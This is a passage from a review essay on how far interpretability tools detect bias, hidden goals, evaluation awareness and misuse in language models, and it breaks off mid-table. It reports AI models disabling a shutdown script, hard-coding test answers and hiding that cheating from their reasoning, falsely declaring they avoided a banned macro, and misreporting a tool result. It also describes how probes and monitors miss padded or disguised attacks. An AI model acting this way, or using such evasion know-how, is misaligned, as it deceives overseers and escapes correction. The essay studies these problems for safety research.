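Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and politics from the millions a sparse autoencoder had found. They added each one to the activations at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias and general knowledge. Strengths between −5 and 5 left the model's knowledge largely unaffected. Its knowledge declined beyond that range, and the model sometimes became unusable at extreme strengths.

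At a strength of 5, a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also tended to lower bias in all nine categories of the test, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy.

Other features had effects that their names did not suggest. Turning "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted the model's answers on immigration by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a feature for immigration itself. The names came from the texts that activated each feature, and Anthropic noted that those texts do not necessarily predict what a feature does when turned up.

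In a limited comparison on the two political topics, Anthropic found that written instructions had about as many side effects as steering, so side effects alone don't make steering the worse choice. But the study also gives no clear reason to prefer features over a well-written prompt. Anthropic didn't compare its features with steering vectors made from labelled examples, a simpler internal method that later did well on hiring.

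### Language models that screen job applicants

The best evidence that work on model internals can reduce bias comes from Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring models, discussed earlier. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and presented each one under both groups' names. This made the two groups equally qualified, so parity and equalised odds did not conflict.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. One instruction explicitly ruled out both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. Two earlier studies, both using otherwise bare prompts, had found that instructions like these were enough to counter bias.

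The instructions failed under more realistic prompts. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, some job locations and text from its careers page, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the verdict made the gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gap was as large as 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. An employer could easily test a prompt, find it fair, and then make it unfair with a change that seems unrelated to race.

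The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but when they deleted it, the gap stayed about the same. The gap also appeared with text from Palantir, for a job in Texas.

Their remedy was the edit from the earlier worked example, which moves activations to the midpoint between two groups. They first rescaled each direction so that no unusually variable activation dominated, and gave it a length of 1. If u is the resulting direction and v is the list of activations for a word, the edit replaces v with

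v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v extends along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that measure. The choice of the midpoint mattered. Setting the measure to zero instead worked for two of the models in early trials, but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short, machine-written scenarios and tested them on real résumés, so they had not fitted the edit to the test. In the four open models, most gaps fell below 1 point. The edit also worked in the test where the only clue to race was a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White, less than those from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse. These colleges also differ in prestige and region, so the gap might have had little to do with race. But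 an edit using a race direction derived from other data greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of the explanation. The internal edit has an advantage over deleting names here, because deleting names would leave the college clue in place.

The edit had costs, and they varied a lot between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU score before and after the edit | Share of candidates accepted, realistic prompts, before and after |
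|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't explain the whole increase for the smallest model. If an edit moves two equally large groups to somewhere between their old acceptance rates, closing a 12-point gap changes the overall rate by at most 6 points. Even with a gap that size for both race and gender, the change would be at most 12 points, but this model's rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer using it would have to check how many people the model accepts as well as which people.

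The researchers did not try retraining the models to be fair, and the only racial groups they compared were Black and White applicants. Most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description, which real screening would normally include.

### Does the result hold up elsewhere?

An earlier, similar attempt was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased race from two smaller models and cut the bias by about half, but the edit carried over poorly to prompts with a different layout. This makes the later success more impressive, but it also suggests that the result depends on details of the method, so independent replication on other models and jobs would be valuable.

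Other work supports the general approach more than the particular numbers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, also adjusted activations because prompts were unreliable. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes steering vectors for eight kinds of bias, each trained on 300 examples. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, extracted a gender direction without labelled data and reported that steering along it reduced gender bias. Directions for social attributes thus seem fairly easy to find.

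Two audits from 2026 tested models from the outside and suggest what an internal edit would have to handle. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models favoured non-White candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive wording, and White candidates when it hinted at exclusion by mentioning cultural fit. Karvonen and Marks had seen bias only in favour of Black candidates. Their formula moves activations to the midpoint from either side, so in principle it should work in both cases if both biases depend on the same direction in activation space, but they had no opportunity to test this.

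*BiasLab* (2026) covers a wider range of workplace attitudes, using 43,200 responses from ten models in 12 languages. All ten models favoured female managers and older workers. These were general preferences rather than decisions about applicants, but they suggest that race and gender are not the only attributes to worry about. Each additional attribute would need its own direction and check for side effects.

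### When an explanation makes a biased model look fair

A model that explains its decisions can still be unfair, though people often hope that explanations will make models fairer. Karvonen and Marks showed Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names, from someone with an electrical engineering degree and a long career in military computing. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model reasoned that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, the model rejected him, citing his military background and lack of experience at modern technology companies.

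A manager who read either explanation alone would probably find it sensible. The problem shows only when the two are compared, and a real employer never receives the same résumé from two people. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which this model's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who relied on the written reasons would have become more confident in a model that favoured some applicants by 10 to 11 points.

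Explanations based on a model's internals can mislead, as can black-box explanations such as written reasoning. Someone who saw that "gender bias awareness" was active in Anthropic's model might be reassured, yet turning that feature up increased the bias score. Tests of erasure can mislead too. A company could apply LEACE, an erasure method, to its applicants' data, train a linear probe to predict gender from the same data, and truthfully report that the probe did no better than chance. But He and colleagues point out that LEACE guarantees this result on the data used to fit it, so the test doesn't show whether a probe could predict the gender of new applicants. It also doesn't show whether the model still treats equally qualified men and women differently.

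An explanation makes decisions fairer only if it is accurate and someone acts on it. SHIFT is the only experiment here in which people read an account of a model's internals, objected to part of it and improved the model as a result. Karvonen and Marks improved their model without reading an explanation of any decision. They chose race and gender beforehand, computed a direction for each and counted interviews. Their success is good evidence for editing internals but gives little support to the idea that explanations produce fairness.

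They also tried to diagnose bias from the models' internals. In an exploratory analysis, they used sparse autoencoders to look for race and gender features that influenced the decision in simple tests, where the models still behaved fairly. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased under realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent. They called the approach promising but drew no firm conclusion.

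The favourable evidence therefore mostly concerns one fairly simple tool, a direction computed from labelled examples of an attribute that someone already suspects. The case for sparse autoencoders is weaker, since word deletion roughly matched SHIFT and Anthropic's features had unpredictable side effects. The case for circuits is weaker still, because researchers located GPT-2's biased attention heads but did not repair them, and SHIFT's circuit served mainly as a list of features to delete. The two most encouraging experiments also share an author, Samuel Marks. A company that runs an open model and worries about race or gender bias has a good method to try, but these experiments offer much less help with a bias that nobody suspects.

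## Does it reveal hidden goals, deception and behaviour that changes under testing?

An employer can swap names on résumés to check a tool's finding that a hiring model is biased, but there is usually no independent way to check a finding that a model has a hidden goal. Researchers have mostly worked around this by training a goal into a model themselves and asking other people, or other models, to find it.

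### A goal planted on purpose

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), led by Samuel Marks. His team trained Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the two stages of training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In the first, the model learned from text that included fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. A user may notice chocolate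 in an omelette recipe, but discovering why the model put it there is hard.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

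This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the successful teams had the training data as well as interpretability tools, and the data may have helped them more. In a later experiment, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents search for incriminating text.

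Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a list of activations into a short description in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², the same accuracy term that a sparse autoencoder uses, but here the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a few dictionary entries. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that the original text never mentions. Their general themes are more reliable.

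The researchers trained this tool only on generic text and gave it to an auditing agent. The agent could now find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations, and found one that linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not help.

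This is better evidence than the original experiment gave that a model's internals can expose a hidden goal, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers read the activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no hint about where to look. The new tool also added nothing when agents could search the text from the first stage of training, where they often typed in "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

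### Fifty-six models with secrets

Testing on a single planted goal can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 target models for *AuditBench* from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

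An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers measured how much each additional tool helped:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
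| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box methods in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts. The same techniques brought no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts.

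Tools that use a model's internals helped the agent with the easiest group, models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The average success rate for this group rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering hurt performance most because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

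Some of the black-box advantage probably came from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue raw text, and the agent succeeded on more than 80% of such models with this technique. Most of the gain disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real hidden goals resemble those in this group, the benchmark suggests that neither black-box nor interpretability tools would add much to ordinary chat.

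An agent can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about regulation helped the agent succeed in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

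Methods that use a model's internals have done better in other tests. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, which introduced the method, oracles beat all the alternatives on two of three tests in which a model concealed information. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models before and after training had made them misaligned. Both oracles and natural language autoencoders identified what had changed much better than a black-box agent did, but a simpler comparison of activations, which needed no training, did even better on average. That comparison requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training.

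A suspect model may also have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) starts from a reference model that matches the suspect's activations on ordinary text, and looks for groups of prompts on which the suspect stands out from it. The signal was strong for planted backdoors and modest for political censorship in Chinese models. Unlike questioning the model, this method doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger beforehand, but a human auditor still has to work out what the unusual prompts have in common.

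Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigating agent had that information. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it has one, and if it doesn't, ten guesses would all be wrong. The benchmark measures how often investigators find hidden behaviours that exist, but gives little evidence about their false positive rate.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

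Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from a model's internals, because the training that creates them changes a small and recognisable part of the network. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour that models already had. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

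An automated system collected thousands of such cases and tested possible explanations by editing the prompt. The researchers then used the results to test a second model, which read the original exchange and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the second model could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times per question.

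None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, and the tools still didn't help after another AI model spent a night optimising how the predictor used them. Several of the researchers had helped develop the oracles and the natural language autoencoders, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but lacked the connection between the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases.

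The quiz results undermine the assumption that a tool which finds planted secrets will also explain what ordinary models do. They don't contradict the successful audits, though. Most of the behaviours in the quiz were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a concealed goal might have a more distinct representation than a mistake about a random number. The quiz also excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

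### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The most useful application of interpretability to a commercial model involved intervening on the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Nanda explains that Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction for awareness of being tested, like the earlier one for gender. When they reran the alignment tests while subtracting this direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

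The experiment shows that the original 0% did not reliably measure how the model would behave elsewhere. The test prompts were the same both times, so the edit must have caused the change. The experiment also gave Anthropic a test that could again detect bad behaviour, which the company needed to tell whether further training had helped.

The 8% is the share of scenarios in which Sonnet misbehaved, and researchers had designed those scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Most conversations contain no such temptation, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Sonnet misbehaves with real users. Even in these scenarios, the true rate without test awareness could be higher, because the edit only partly suppressed that awareness and some good behaviour may still have depended on it. The rate could also be lower, because the direction may carry some of the model's general caution, and subtracting that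 would make the model behave worse than it would with a real user. Subtracting random directions of the same size can show whether any disturbance has the same effect, but it can't rule out a loss of caution, because a random direction is unlikely to carry that caution.

The result also doesn't show that Sonnet was pursuing a secret goal. People behave differently in a fire drill without deceiving anyone, and a model that recognises an artificial scenario may just be responding to it as one. A black-box alternative would be to make the tests more realistic, but developers would still need a way to tell whether the model has noticed that it is being tested.

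Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this directly in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's tests tells the model that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Opus declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations did mention a test, and referred to a scenario constructed to manipulate the model.

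Across 16 sets of tests, the researchers examined descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random positions in each response. They flagged a response as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned it. They flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of the sets, and in seven of those the model's writing never showed any such awareness. As a control, they examined 50 real coding sessions and flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

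Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they made prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, although a score of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure it was being tested.

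It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The researchers object that the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both objections are reasonable, but only a direct comparison would show how much they matter. An activation oracle might also favour whichever option comes last in a question, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed.

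### What internal analysis has added to Anthropic's audits

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The one for Opus 4.6 describes at least one puzzle that researchers solved by analysing the model's internals during the audit before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but not the reply. They searched for such conversations and found them.

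That was a bug, not a hidden goal. A case closer to deception came from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model. The model was told not to use macros in a programming task, but it used one and added a line to the program declaring that it hadn't. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead them, although nothing it wrote showed this.

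Anyone who read the program could see the macro and the false declaration next to it. The internals added evidence about the motive. That could matter a great deal, since a developer would respond differently to a deliberate trick than to a careless comment, but Karvonen and colleagues' results give least reason to trust claims of this kind. In discussing system cards, they call causal claims based on these tools "suggestive evidence". They add that most such case studies don't say what a person would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

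An experiment on Opus 4.6 strengthened such a claim about a model's motive by changing the supposed cause. The model was asked for a random odd number, but when its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even one. It never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers more often, and a random steering vector had less effect. The setting was far simpler than a real audit.

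### Probes for deception

Reading descriptions of activations is slow, so a company may want an automatic alarm, such as a deception probe. This works like the earlier gender probe, but uses honest and deceptive answers instead of men's and women's résumés.

Someone first has to decide which answers are deceptive, which is difficult because a false statement may be an honest mistake and a misleading one may not be planned. In another test of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Opus gave the correct answer but misreported what the calculator had returned and didn't mention the disagreement. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. Two careful people could easily label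 this example differently, and a probe trained on their labels would reflect that disagreement.

Genuine examples are also rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains probes to detect three kinds of deception in AI agents that use tools: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The researchers had too few real cases of concealment and equivocation, so they wrote 12 scenario templates, each with a verifiable fact, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash generate matching honest and deceptive dialogues. They ran the real and generated transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations.

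The templates make the labels much clearer, but when GLM processes a dialogue that Gemini wrote, its activations come from reading a lie rather than telling one. The activations may be similar in both cases, but a probe could still learn to recognise how Gemini writes dishonest characters instead of learning to detect deception. Finding out which it has learned requires testing it on deception that the monitored model produces itself.

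Reported detection rates depend heavily on the type of deception. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on the open model Qwen 3 32B, which changed its answers to please the user and then invented other reasons for them. A probe scored 0.77 at telling these responses from ordinary ones. This means it would give a randomly chosen sycophantic response a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had used to train it, so the figure is probably too high. An activation oracle scored 0.60.

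Even a much better probe would be hard to rely on if deception is rare. Suppose an agent deceives its user in 1 task out of every 1,000, and a probe catches 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of honest tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. That might be fine if each alarm led to a closer look by a second model, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for accusing the agent of having a hidden goal.

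### When reading the reasoning was enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated an apparent case of Gemini 2.5 Pro resisting shutdown, and didn't need its more advanced tools to do so. The model was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut it down before it had finished. The shutdown script was on the same computer, and the model sometimes disabled it, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

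Nanda told Wiblin that this behaviour had worried him, while his manager expected it to be boring. The team first read the model's chain of thought. Sometimes the model reasoned that it had orders to finish the problems and couldn't do so if it was shut down. At other times it considered whether the script was a puzzle that the user wanted it to solve. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the resistance fell to zero. It stayed at zero when they told the model that they would delete it afterwards and replace it with a better model.

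So the model was confused by conflicting instructions, at least in this setting. The second step, changing the prompt, was essential because a model's written reasoning can be wrong about what caused its behaviour, as it was in the hiring study. It tested the explanation in the same way that renaming the inputs tested the explanation of the coding error. It also took far less work than a study of the internals, and was more convincing than a description of activations alone would have been.

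Nanda gives a reason to expect written reasoning to stay useful for the most worrying cases. A language model may have around 100 layers, and each can perform only a step or so before the model has to produce a word. In practice, he thinks, a model manages perhaps 5 to 10 steps of real reasoning this way. If it writes its reasoning down, it can use each result in the next round and continue for any number of steps. A complicated plot would therefore be hard to carry out without writing some of it down. Recognising a test takes much less reasoning, which fits the finding that Opus 4.6 often seemed to do so without writing it down.

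This advantage is fragile. Nanda describes an OpenAI study in which models pretended to solve programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. Their reasoning often showed this. After the researchers trained the models to stop expressing such thoughts, the cheating continued but no longer appeared in the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, which makes reading the chain of thought a weaker baseline for interpretability to beat.

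### A clean result from a partial search

If a tool finds signs of deception, researchers can follow them up with other experiments. If it finds nothing, what they should conclude depends on how much the search would have missed. Suppose there is a prior chance p that a model is deceptive, and a chance m that the search would detect the deception if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the model is deceptive after a clean result is

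p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

This example assumes a 10% chance that a model is deceptive before testing. Nanda hopes for a tool that could pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. If deception were as easy to find as any other concept, such a tool would have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of detecting it when present. A clean result would then lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 2%. With a catalogue of only 3% of the model's features, the chance of detection might be 3%, and a clean result would lower the chance of deception only to 9.7%.

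Deception may well be harder to find than other things in a model. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that it could be in whatever part of the model researchers don't understand. Sparse autoencoders learn mainly the concepts that appear often in their training text, and a hidden goal may rarely be active, so they could miss it. If a tool covers 81% of concepts but would detect only 30% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance of deception from 10% to only about 7%. The share of a network that researchers have explained can therefore be a very misleading guide to how safe it is.

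Detection also depends on which positions in a response researchers sample. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected the suspicion, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from responses that ran to thousands. If the suspicion is visible at 1% of positions, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 positions. The choice of layer mattered in a similar way in the earlier audit of the reward-seeking model, where a tool applied to the wrong layer of the network would have missed the hidden objective.

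Using several tools helps only if they fail in different cases. Two independent tools that each miss 20% of hidden goals would together miss 4%. If both miss the same ones, they would still miss 20%, and a second clean result would raise confidence without adding evidence. Activation oracles seem particularly likely to create unjustified confidence because they answer in fluent English whether or not they have read anything useful. In one test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read identical phrases from a model that had all the information it needed and from one that didn't. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that became unable to name a concept after further training, although other methods could still find it in the activations. The failing oracles were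 usually confident. An auditor would want a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) says that current oracles don't provide one.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Partial searches are still useful, because an inexpensive tool that catches a third of hidden goals is worth running on every model. But a developer who releases a model because of a clean result needs to know how often the tool misses hidden goals, and the only practical way to estimate this is to plant goals and count how many it finds. In AuditBench, the results depended on how the goals were planted. Tools that helped when models had learned their secrets from documents were a slight hindrance when models had been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which of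 these models an actually deceptive model would resemble.

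## Does it help monitor, steer and edit models?

Researchers can test a probe for hidden goals only on the few cases they know about, most of which they created themselves. Misuse is easier to study, because a security expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Companies already run misuse probes in commercial products, mainly because the probes take little compute to run.

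### Monitoring

To catch such requests, a company can have a second language model read every conversation. That model has to process each word from scratch, which can double the cost of the service if it is as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of this expense because it uses activations the first model has already computed to answer, and only has to calculate a weighted sum of them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate model. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per word. A small separate model with 4 billion internal settings needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The ratio grows with the size of the separate model, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate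 of roughly a millionfold.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their baseline was a Gemini model with written instructions to classify the same requests. They deliberately made the test requests different from the training ones:

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several messages | Missed attacks disguised in a story |
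|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe gives each word a score and takes the mean, so it fails on long prompts. Suppose ten words of an attack score 5 each and every other word scores −1. In a 20-word prompt, the mean is 2, above a threshold of 0. If the attacker adds 1,000 words of harmless code, the mean drops to −0.94 and the probe misses the attack. The improved probe averages over windows of ten words and takes the highest average, so it would score 5 in both cases.

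Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of scores, and any one of them could be high by accident. One variant caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues claim in places that their best probes outperform the language models, but their main results don't support this. Flash had an overall error rate of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the improved probe and 2.38% for the best probe of any kind, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms. But a probe this cheap can be useful without being more accurate than Flash. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash, the error rate was slightly lower than Flash's alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The work informed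 the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but it did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's system gives a better idea of what a probe adds to an existing defence. The company guards its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In the newest version, a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three earlier designs:

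| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise a 40-fold reduction in compute from the second design to the last. Only part of that reduction comes from interpretability. Using two classifiers in sequence, along with more efficient software and newer models, had already reduced compute 5.4-fold, and adding the probe reduced it by a further factor of about 8.

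The apparent gain in security is much less certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, compared with five in 569,000 on the previous version. If the two were equally secure, testers would still find one or none about 48% of the time. Refusals of real traffic rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe made the defence need far less compute with no measurable loss of protection, which is a substantial practical success.

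A probe may also detect attacks that a text classifier misses. On about 7,000 saved attack conversations, the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Probes can also be compared with simple text classifiers, which take little compute too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes this comparison on the scale used earlier for sycophancy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar data, every probe scored at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, a published probing method called Latent Guard fell to a median of 0.62, below the 0.75 of a classifier that only counts words. Ordinary linear probes beat word counts by 0.06 but did no better than classifiers built on sentence embeddings,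 which are numerical summaries of a text from another model. The exception was prompts that put a request in a different frame. With 2,000 labelled examples of each kind, the probe beat the embedding classifier by 0.11 on these prompts and scored higher in all 15 models.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a similar loss of advantage. Probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on one set of prompts, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On a second set, written by different authors, they scored 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Adding a classification question to the end of the prompt before reading the activations is a partial remedy. It improved detection on unfamiliar test sets in *Prompted to Discriminate*.

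### Steering

A monitor leaves the model's behaviour alone, whereas steering uses the same activations to change it. The usual direction is the difference of averages from the earlier hiring example:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations with the behaviour and h⁻ for activations without it. Steering replaces each h with

h′ = h + αw

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Suppose a model has only two activations, and someone records them for flattering and candid answers to three prompts:

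| Prompt | Flattering | Candid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
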